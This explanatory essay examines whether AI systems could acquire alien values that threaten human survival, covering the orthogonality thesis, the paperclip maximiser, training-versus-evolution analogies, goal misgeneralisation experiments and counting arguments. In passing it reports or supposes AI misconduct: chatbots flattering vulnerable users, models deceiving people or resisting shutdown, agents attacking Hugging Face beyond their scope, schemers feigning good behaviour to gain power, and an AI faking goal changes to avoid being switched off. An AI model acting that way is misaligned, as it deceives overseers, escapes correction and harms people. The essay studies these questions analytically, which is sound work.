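# Alien values in AI systems and the risk to human survival

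## What does it mean for an AI's values to be alien?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has alien values if its goals or ethical principles differ radically from any that humans hold, either in their content or in how the system applies them to new cases. The worry is that a powerful enough system with such values could change the world in ways that people would not survive, even if it bore them no ill will. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Problem* (2024), published by the nonprofit to which both belong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods.

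The wider field is more guarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists "loss of control" among the emerging risks, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it concluded that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Within the AI companies, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, used the word "alien" in the title of an essay in September 2026.

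### Goals and training

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one out, but people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they care about. Bostrom, a philosopher, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a very intelligent system is very good at reaching its goals, whatever they are. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

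To say that an AI "wants" something means that its behaviour steers towards it, and does not imply that the AI has feelings. Values in this sense also include principles about how to act. A system with consequentialist motivation chooses actions by their outcomes. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) contrasts this with an agent that refuses to lie because the act would be a lie, even if refusing means it will predictably tell five lies later.

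Developers do not write such goals into present AI systems by hand. A deep-learning model consists of layers of connected nodes, and it learns from examples as an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). This is a form of optimisation, a search for the option that scores highest on some measure. A language model is first pretrained to predict a very large body of mostly human text. During later reinforcement learning, the model acts, a judge scores what it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Pachocki (2026) in *An Alien Mind*, the judge is usually another AI, which compares the behaviour with a written specification or "constitution". He describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of one simple step repeated on an enormous scale, and compares studying it to neuroscience, where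 researchers have found many small mechanisms but no full account of the whole.

The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and the two can differ. Suppose that developers want a model to help its users, and reward it when users say that it has helped. Most of the training data fits the aim of being helpful and the aim of earning approval equally well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that present models have learned to seek approval, and that this probably helps to explain why some have continued to flatter users who were at risk of psychosis. Which aim a model learns to pursue depends on generalisation, which is how behaviour learned in training carries over to different situations.

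A system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour conflict with what its developers intended, which can happen without its values being alien. A chatbot that flatters for approval, for example, has a familiar human fault. When Carlsmith reviewed the record in November 2025, he found that models caught deceiving people or resisting shutdown had mostly done so for reasons a person could readily understand, such as finishing the task. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal. An AI could also have alien values without being misaligned. If a programmer deliberately built an AI to compute digits of pi for ever, its goal would be bizarre, but it would be doing what the programmer intended.

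### Alien in origin, in content and in generalisation

Every current language model is alien in origin, because training produced it, whereas evolution and upbringing produced us. Pachocki writes that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, we cannot assume that it follows human principles by default or extends them as a human would. This removes a reason for confidence, but it does not show what principles the system has. Bostrom compares an artificial mind with an extraterrestrial. The extraterrestrial would presumably have evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, temperature, injury or its offspring, or, if it belonged to a social species, about loyalty and free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, so it can be less like us than the extraterrestrial is.

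An AI can have a strange origin and still have familiar values. Carlsmith points out that pretraining on human text forces a model to learn early what people mean by "helpfulness" or "honesty". He thinks this makes such concepts more likely to shape its motives, though a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. Bad behaviour may also have a human source, in what people write about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that what the pretraining text contains about AI affects how aligned the finished model is, and that the effect persists through later training. If that text mostly depicts AI systems misbehaving, whether in fiction or in technical papers on safety, the model may become more inclined to misbehave, which the paper calls self-fulfilling misalignment.

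Values are alien in content when they aim at things that no human wants for their own sake. The standard examples come from Bostrom, who describes an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate decimals of pi indefinitely, or to maximise the number of paperclips in all the space and time it can affect. He adds that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like these than one with human-like values. He made this claim in 2012, before pretraining on human text became the usual method, and it is most convincing for goals that a programmer specifies. It does not directly apply to systems that learn from human writing.

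Human beings could hold such values too, at least in principle. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an imaginary hedonist who cares about all his future experiences except those on future Tuesdays. When he plans ahead, he would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than mild pain on any other day. He has an ordinary human origin, but nobody shares his preference. Values with strange content also do not necessarily generalise strangely. The digits of pi are the same everywhere, so an AI devoted to them would pursue its goal in a new situation just as a human mathematician would expect.

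Alien generalisation is harder to spot, because the AI uses our moral words and agrees with us about familiar cases, then applies the words differently in new ones. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical AI that has picked up a preference for "free people getting what they want". It might decide that all life forms count nearly equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. Most readers would agree with the AI's principle and see no sign of danger in its wording.

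Pachocki treats generalisation as the fundamental challenge of alignment. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to accomplish its given goal, from value alignment, which is whether it can hold high-level principles and act reasonably on them when its objectives conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar or adversarial. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents respected one boundary by not tricking people into helping them, but they took other actions that were out of scope and went against the spirit of what training had taught them in other settings. One would hope that a person who understood why the staff were off limits would have seen that the servers were too. Still, people also keep one rule while breaking a closely related one, and the incident looks more like patchy learning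 than a foreign morality.

An AI's judgements will almost certainly diverge from human ones somewhere, so it matters a good deal where they do. Carlsmith draws a comparison with image classifiers. People can deliberately create pictures that a classifier misreads but no human would, yet classifiers are reliable enough for much real use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. Humans also disagree with one another about hard cases. He therefore thinks that strange internal workings are not enough to make a model alien in a sense that matters for safety. His test is whether the behaviour of the whole system departs from ours in practice and with catastrophic results. Pachocki is less reassured by success so far. He writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, and he thinks anyone is unlikely to develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI.

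### Hostility, indifference and a small concern

An AI with alien values may or may not be hostile to people. A hostile AI would have human death or suffering among its final goals, so it would put effort into finding the last survivors, or it might keep people alive in order to hurt them. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect an AI that does not resent us but steers towards something that looks pointless to us, with our extinction as "a side effect".

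Indifference means giving human survival no weight, for or against. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die along the way. An indifferent AI has no reason to pursue anyone who is neither in its way nor useful as material. It may also treat people very well for as long as their cooperation serves its goals, so good treatment is weak evidence of good will. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly argues that a current system that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time need not be 95 per cent nice, because many different motives could produce the same conduct.

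An AI might instead care about people slightly, but less than about its other goals. *But why would the AI kill us* gives the example of horses. They lost their economic use, but some are still around because some humans enjoy having them. An AI that felt the same way about humans would not kill them, as long as it enjoyed having them around more than whatever it could build from their bodies. People might then survive, but on the AI's terms. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might preserve humanity in a form edited to suit its own taste, much as a nature lover might remove agonising parasites from the wild if they could. They doubt that a slight concern of the right kind is likely to arise, but other writers think it quite possible.

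### The argument in numbered steps

Carlsmith, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, set out the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in November 2025 as three premises and a conclusion. In paraphrase:

1. If developers build AI systems with anything like current techniques, the systems will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training.
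2. What such drives most favour is a world that humans would regard as basically worthless.
3. A superintelligence with such drives could get what it most favours, because it could take over the world and then optimise hard for its own values.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with such techniques, it will take over and produce a world that is basically worthless to humans.

The conclusion is conditional, so doubts about how soon anyone will build a superintelligence don't affect it. Carlsmith also regards the argument as one version of an older, more general worry, which replaces "strange" in premise 1 with "not exactly right".

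Yudkowsky and Soares divide the argument a little differently. According to *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Sable is the AI in the book's fictional scenario), chapter 3 argues that greater intelligence goes together with initiative and the pursuit of one's own ends. Chapter 4 argues that those ends will be weird, and at least slightly different from what anyone asked for. Chapter 5 argues that even small differences are enough for an AI to prefer a world without us. Carlsmith's version has no separate premise corresponding to chapter 3, but the argument needs one, because strange drives give an AI a reason to take over only if at least one of them concerns the state of the world over a long period. His version also concludes that the world would be worthless, which doesn't quite imply human extinction unless one adds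 that the AI would leave no part of that world to people.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports premise 3 by arguing that AI progress will not stop at the human level. It cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and could beat any human player three days later. It also notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. These are good reasons to expect machines to outperform humans at a great many tasks, but the claim that such a machine could seize the world needs separate support.

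Critics reject different steps of the argument. Carlsmith doubts premise 1 because of what models learn from human text, although he finds it plausible that their motives would look very strange if we understood them. He accepts premise 2 for any system that optimises the long-term future extremely hard. He mainly disputes the step from premise 3 to the conclusion, because a system that could take over might still choose not to. He thinks developers can aim for AI that follows instructions safely even if its drives are odd. Other opponents of premise 1 reject the comparison between training and natural selection that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on, and some think selective breeding is a better comparison. Critics who expect an AI to keep a small concern for people can fully accept premise 1. They object to premise 2, or to the added step from a world without value to a world without people.

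Another objection is that no system could fit both premise 1 and premise 3, because a mind intelligent enough to take over the world would also see that counting sand is not worth doing and would give up the goal. Bostrom countered this idea with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

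## Can a highly intelligent system have goals that humans find pointless or wrong?

The orthogonality thesis takes its name from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, so that each point represents an agent with a particular combination of the two. According to the thesis, nearly every point is logically possible, so we could infer very little about a system's goals from its intelligence.

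Intelligence here means only skill at prediction and planning. Philosophers often use "rationality" for something more demanding that includes a sense of which ends are worth having. Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't care about his pleasure or pain on future Tuesdays, may be irrational in that sense, but he could still be a superb planner. So someone who thinks no fully rational being would devote itself to paperclips can accept the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom prefers this narrower notion of intelligence because it is more useful for predicting what a system would do, and a system that wasn't fully rational could still be very powerful.

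### Hume and Kant on where goals come from

One argument for the thesis draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that action requires a desire as well as beliefs. A thirsty walker who learns that a well is poisoned stops wanting to drink from it, but only because she already wants to stay alive. On this view, new knowledge can change what an agent wants as a means to its final goals, but not the final goals themselves. An AI could therefore learn everything about human suffering without gaining a motive to prevent it.

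*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) contrasts this with the view of Kantians, who hold that only some things are worth wanting and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. It sketches one way this could happen. Any rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with almost any goal. A superintelligence trying to understand why the universe exists might discover some cosmic purpose, which might change what it wants. Developers would then find it hard to fix an advanced system's values in advance, though the values it arrived at might be better than the ones they chose. The essay offers this only as a possibility and concedes that a machine could be extremely effective without being a rational agent in the Kantian sense.

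Bostrom thinks the thesis can be true even if Hume was wrong. Some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them. An agent might also be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or a system might be built so differently from us that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, so a theory about how the two relate would not apply to it.

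### Swapping the goal of a planner

The other main support comes from how planning works. In standard decision theory, an agent compares actions by their expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, U(o) is how well that outcome satisfies the agent's goal, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. P contains the agent's knowledge of the world, and U, the utility function, contains its goal. An engineer could replace U without changing P. The agent would then predict the future as well as before but choose different actions.

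Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He points out that the thesis is trivially true for any AI with a separate, programmed utility function, since that function can be swapped for another, but he acknowledges that many systems, including neural networks, have no such part. The best of his several arguments for these systems involves an "Oracle", an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone connected an Oracle to an AI with human-level ability and an odd goal, the lesser AI could ask what each available action would lead to and pick whichever served its goal best. The pair would then amount to a superintelligence with that odd goal. So anyone who denies the thesis seems forced to say that nobody could ever build an Oracle. A critic might accept this, arguing that any system able to answer such questions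 would have goals of its own and might refuse, but that is a strong claim about a device that only has to make predictions.

Armstrong also appeals to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No real computer could run AIXI, but he argues that an agent like it could design an AI that could be built and would pursue the same goal. The preprint *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* replies that AIXI's performance depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, the abstract computer that interprets its program. Changing that machine can make AIXI perform arbitrarily well or badly. This is a good reason not to treat AIXI as the best possible agent for every goal, but it weakens the thesis less, because the thesis requires only that, for nearly any goal, someone could build some agent that pursues it well.

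*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) presents a more serious challenge from biology. It argues that evolution shaped perception, learning and reasoning to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and intelligence is "inherently value-laden". The paper concludes that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate.

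In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that to refute the thesis, one has to show that a system can acquire certain abilities only if it has certain final goals. The biological argument has this form, but its evidence comes from creatures that evolved. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to excel at nearly any scoring rule they choose, even a silly one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because doing so collects points. Dung treats the scoring rule as fixing the system's goal, but by "goal" he means only a pattern of behaviour. He leaves open whether a wide variety of scoring rules could also produce the broad real-world competence of a superintelligence. If only a few could, the thesis would need qualifying.

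### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration of the thesis is an AI whose only goal is to maximise paperclips, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. In the formula above, U(o) is the number of paperclips in outcome o. Suppose one plan leaves people alone and yields a billion paperclips, while another uses up the Earth and yields a trillion. If both plans are equally likely to succeed, the second scores a thousand times higher. The deaths it causes do not lower its score, because U counts only paperclips.

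Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, ask the reader to imagine arguing for their life with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it were about to kill you because of an arithmetic mistake, you could point out the mistake, but it has made none, so the only argument that could sway it is that sparing you would lead to more paperclips. It would also be unlikely to replace its goal with a better one. It would judge any alternative, such as making thumbtacks, by how many paperclips would result, so it would nearly always keep the goal it has.

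The example shows that an AI can be competent without caring about people. But it assumes, rather than predicts, that an AI has acquired a single simple goal with no upper limit, that the goal is stable, and that the AI has the power to carry it out. Each of these assumptions needs its own defence.

Many people also read the story as one about an AI that takes an order too literally, which is much less plausible today. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we cannot assume a superintelligence would understand morality or human instructions so poorly. Even a present-day language model can easily explain why nobody who asks for paperclips wants the Earth destroyed. Better understanding will prevent the disaster if the AI is trying to do what people meant, but not if it is trying to do something else.

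### Goals that do not fit every mind

Armstrong concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals cannot be combined with some levels of intelligence. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complex goal. Even a capable system would be crippled by a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down, or that took twenty years to consult for each decision.

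Other goals undermine the system that has them. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. An agent might also want to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. A Gödel statement is, roughly, a true statement that a given formal system cannot prove, so each time the agent improved itself, it would face a new statement it couldn't prove. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of manageable complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Making paperclips meets both conditions, so these exceptions offer little reassurance.

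An agent might also have strategic reasons to change its goal. Miller and his co-authors imagine a paperclip-making AI that is still weak enough for its programmers to switch off. It could promise to look after them, but they would have no reason to believe it, because it would gain nothing by keeping the promise once it was powerful. So it rewrites its own utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and later makes the change easy to inspect. This serves its original goal, because an AI that people trust enough to leave running will make more paperclips than one they have switched off.

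The change makes sense only if the AI expects to do better by its old goal, cares how others will treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe. Miller and colleagues conclude that such cases refute a strong version of the thesis, which holds that nearly any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment. The cases do not refute a weak version, which requires only that each such pair be compatible in some environment. They say the full thesis applies to an AI that is already far more powerful than everyone else, because it would have no need to bargain. An AI that had honestly rewritten itself while weak would keep its new concern for people after it became strong. But it would have served its original goal even better by faking the change, if it could, so the protection depends on whether people can tell a real change from a fake one.

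### Two notions of intelligence

The argument so far has assumed that a brilliant planner could leave its own final goal unexamined. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this assumption hides a flaw in the standard case for extinction risk. They reconstruct that case with two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. In their view, the first premise is about general intelligence, meaning human intelligence to a greater degree, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. They think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but that the argument is invalid because the word changes meaning between them.

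Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using the same notion of intelligence in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis, because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superintelligence should be able to do this better. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the system would be dangerous. A chess program plays superbly but never considers anything beyond the board. To threaten humanity, it would have to widen its view of the problem, as a general does when she gives up a battle to win the war, whereas a foot soldier just looks for the best way to carry out his orders. Müller and Cannon imagine an enormously improved Go program that realises it cannot win if someone turns it off, and they ask why it would not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

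Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, distinguishes between what an AI can consider and what it would come to believe. A Go-playing program can certainly consider whether something matters more than Go, but greater intelligence might make it less likely to believe so, just as greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "matters more" means "matters more by the program's own goal", the claim is false, and a superintelligence would see that. Noticing the off switch helps the program win, while giving up Go does not, so the distinction that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary follows from the program's goal. Häggström sees no need for a second notion of intelligence, because all the reasoning in these examples serves some goal.

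This answers the charge of invalidity if final goals are stable, but humans seem to change theirs. Häggström suggests that we do so because we don't clearly know what we want. Dung suggests that our true final goals may be drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. Neither suggestion gives much support to the expectation that an AI will have a single fixed aim, because systems trained by present methods have no clearly written goal either, and in this respect they may be more like us than like the paperclip maximiser. Their goals might well shift as they reflect, but nothing so far implies that they would shift towards human values. Armstrong notes that a developer's failure to give an AI the intended goal is no reason to expect all AIs to end up with the same goal, since accidents could just as easily make their goals more varied.

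Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe. They don't regard such an AI as a superintelligence, but that would make little difference to the people affected.

### Would moral knowledge change its goal?

Häggström's answer assumes that "better" has no meaning independent of an agent's goals. Many philosophers disagree, and their view supports a more ambitious argument that a superintelligence would have to be moral. In paraphrase:

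1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. These truths can be known, so a superintelligence would discover them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

Premise 1 is a respectable philosophical position. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41 per cent favoured internalism, and 45 per cent favoured its denial, externalism. These figures don't show how many hold both realism and internalism, as the argument requires, and Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists. If realism is false, there are no moral facts for the AI to discover, so the argument fails.

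Bostrom replies to premise 2 that understanding moral facts might require some faculty other than skill at planning. This reply works well for a powerful but lopsided system, but less well for a full superintelligence, which would surely outperform us at moral reasoning too. Dung is willing to suppose that such a superintelligence would write the best papers in ethics. He also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion, based partly on evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If they do, most routes to superintelligence might also produce a moral sense. Dung objects that this confuses understanding morality with caring about it. His objection is weaker if the responsiveness Railton describes includes motivation, but then evidence about human psychopaths would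 have to apply to machines that learn very differently.

Dung's main reply is to premise 3. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strict internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't making genuine moral judgements, because a judgement that fails to motivate doesn't count as one. Internalism is therefore a claim about when to call something a moral judgement, and it does not predict what a clever system will do. If a superintelligence announced that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, internalists would conclude only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Weaker forms of internalism help the argument even less. Some apply only to agents who are psychologically normal or practically rational, which an AI might not be, and many allow other motives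 to outweigh the moral one.

The argument thus depends on using "knowing a moral truth" in two senses. Intelligence may well guarantee the professor's kind of knowledge, but under internalism, only genuine moral judgements guarantee motivation. A Kantian could try to link such knowledge to motivation by arguing that the professor's indifference is a failure of reasoning that would also show up in her other work. That argument would challenge the orthogonality thesis, but it would require evidence that moral indifference makes a system worse at prediction or planning.

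Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combination of views that would have to be true for any sufficiently intelligent agent to be moral. He is sceptical of it but thinks it deserves some probability, which should lower estimates of the risk, though not to zero. He also admits that his argument that an AI's goals would be stable is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which the Tall Order would rule out. He credits Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, that reflection might lead AIs towards one of a limited number of stable goals. In that case, developers would have to start each system close enough to a good one. Even if every superintelligence did become moral, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured their survival, which some moral theories do not guarantee.

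### From possible to probable

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents could exist, not about how likely they are. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most printed books are not, because people don't choose letters at random. Developers don't choose goals at random either. Armstrong expects a particular team to build the first advanced AIs, using particular methods to hit a narrow target. He thinks the thesis is useful to that team mainly as a warning that intelligence alone will not make the goals good. Bostrom likewise says deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare.

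*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes that developers who train a very capable system have no guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, so they should not be extremely confident, before they deploy it, that its goals are safe. This is much weaker than the claim that its goals will be lethal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that in every known case of a system learning the wrong goal, the error was far smaller than a catastrophe would require, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems, such as one that collects keys when it should be opening chests. Dung thinks that the risk is significant if superintelligence is likely and harmless goals are very difficult to instil, and he describes both as strong assumptions. How difficult it is to instil harmless goals depends on how training affects a system, which the orthogonality thesis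 does not address.

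## Would present training methods produce alien values?

Training rewards what a model does but has no separate way to check why the model did it. Two motives that lead to the same behaviour in every training situation therefore receive the same reward. The difference between them becomes visible only when the model meets a situation in which they lead to different actions.

In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an AI's goals may differ from the intended ones by imagining an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colours. They think it would most likely end up with a mixture of such preferences. Any of these would get the barn painted, but if the owner went on holiday, an AI that worked for approving looks would have no reason to carry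 on, and one that liked bright colours might switch to orange. They describe a chatbot's friendliness as the current balance between many forces inside it, and they expect that balance to change once the system is smarter and has more control over its surroundings.

Many motives could fit the same training record, but some may be much easier to learn than others, and a developer who anticipates the holiday can include it in the training. The argument for alien values therefore also needs to show that training tends to settle on strange motives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this by comparing training to evolution.

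### A taste for sugar

Natural selection trained our ancestors, in a loose sense, by preserving the genes of those who left more descendants. It gave them narrow desires that helped spread their genes in the conditions of the time, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food, rather than a general desire to spread their genes. As Soares explained on Clearer Thinking, that taste led people to eat healthily until they invented Oreos and Doritos. The taste had not changed, but technology had created unhealthy ways to satisfy it.

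Sucralose separates the taste from its original benefit even more completely, because it is sweet but supplies almost none of the energy that made sweetness useful. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases the book as arguing that hardly anyone could have foreseen our liking for ice cream, sucralose or contraceptive sex. Someone watching early humans look for ripe fruit could reasonably have concluded that they wanted nourishment.

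In the analogy, the training score corresponds to reproductive success, and the taste for sugar corresponds to whatever drives an AI picks up. People with food factories can make sucralose, which satisfies the taste for sugar but provides almost no nutrition. A superintelligence could likewise make whatever best satisfied its drives, and this might have little or nothing to do with helping us.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that hardly anyone queues to donate sperm or eggs, although donors could have hundreds of offspring. They also ran an online poll asking whether people would pay a dollar for a million children to be born, each with one of the respondent's chromosomes. A person has 46 chromosomes, so this is equivalent to about 21,739 children. About 51 per cent of the more than 1,500 respondents accepted. When the price was $10,000, only 30 per cent did. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against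 taking the polls too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

Carlsmith objects that natural selection could not make humans care directly about inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well a person's genes spread through their own children and those of relatives, because until quite recently humans had no such concept. Evolution could only work through substitutes such as sweetness. A pretrained language model probably has concepts such as honesty before developers start rewarding honesty, so training can build on them. The AI researcher Quintin Pope had already made much the same point in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*.

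This is a good objection, and the human case offers some support for it. Our ancestors had the concept of their own child, and most parents love their children directly. But pretraining gives a model several wrong targets along with the right one. For example, the model also has the concepts of sounding honest and of pleasing whoever scores its answers, and these fit most of the training data as well.

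Critics who prefer a comparison with selective breeding also note that a dog breeder has a result in mind, inspects each litter and can change course, while natural selection has no aim and makes no checks. Even so, a breeder sees only how the dogs behave in the places where people keep them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects more generally that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables and analogies. Evolution is a real example of an optimisation process producing minds that do not share its "objective", but we cannot infer from a single example how often this happens, or how far the minds produced by a different process would depart from its objective.

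### Coins, mazes and keys

Researchers have produced the same kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, on a small scale. It occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. It used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else scored. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall.

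The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why such results need a baseline. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin on the right. When they moved the coin, the agent still got it in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, since an agent heading right will often run into the coin by accident. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

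Langosco and colleagues found similar errors elsewhere:

- When the cheese in a maze was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner and ignored cheese placed anywhere else.
- An agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials it usually went for the gem, 89 per cent of the time once the researchers excluded cases where the red line blocked the way. The reward had never settled whether colour or shape mattered.
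- In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests and scored only for the chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the spare keys were useless.

In the last of these cases, the agents had come to pursue something useful only as a means as if it were a final goal. So a correct reward does not guarantee a correct goal, even in a simple game. But these goals are hardly alien. A person who had only ever found coins on the right might run that way too, at least until they noticed one somewhere else. The agents also had no pretraining on human text, so they had no existing concept of a coin for the reward to build on, which makes them more like evolving animals than language models.

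The errors were also easier to correct than one might expect. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. The agent learned to go for the coin rather than learning some convoluted rule that also fit the extra examples. Developers can use this remedy when they know which situations to add, but it is much harder to apply to situations they cannot safely stage, such as a real opportunity to seize power.

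### Can we count the possible goals?

Some researchers expect AIs to have bad goals because bad goals far outnumber good ones. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of this argument: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. A superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with our survival. So unless training strongly favours those goals, the AI will probably end up with a different one.

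Carlsmith used a version of this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A scheming AI performs well in training to gain power later. An AI with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to do this, so very many different goals would lead to high scores. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score as well. Carlsmith estimated a 25 per cent chance that using ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme would produce schemers. This matters for alien values because a schemer's good behaviour would reveal almost nothing about what it ultimately wanted.

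Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) with a parody. They took the case of a neural network learning to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is

19,999^100,000,000

Training used only 992 problems. The number of assignments that get all of these right is still

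19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

The network learned to add, even though nearly all the functions that fit its training examples give nonsense for every other pair of numbers. If counting those functions were a reliable way to predict what a network learns, this one should almost certainly have memorised the examples and failed on new ones.

Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. The researchers deliberately rewarded failure on unseen examples, and the resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but did no better than chance on new data. In one demonstration, ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new examples, although there were nearby solutions with less than 53 per cent. Ordinary training therefore does not pick at random from all the solutions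 that fit the training data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any. Its answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Treating the six faces of a die as equally likely gives the right result, but treating every orientation in space as equally likely would lead us to expect dice to come to rest on a corner often.

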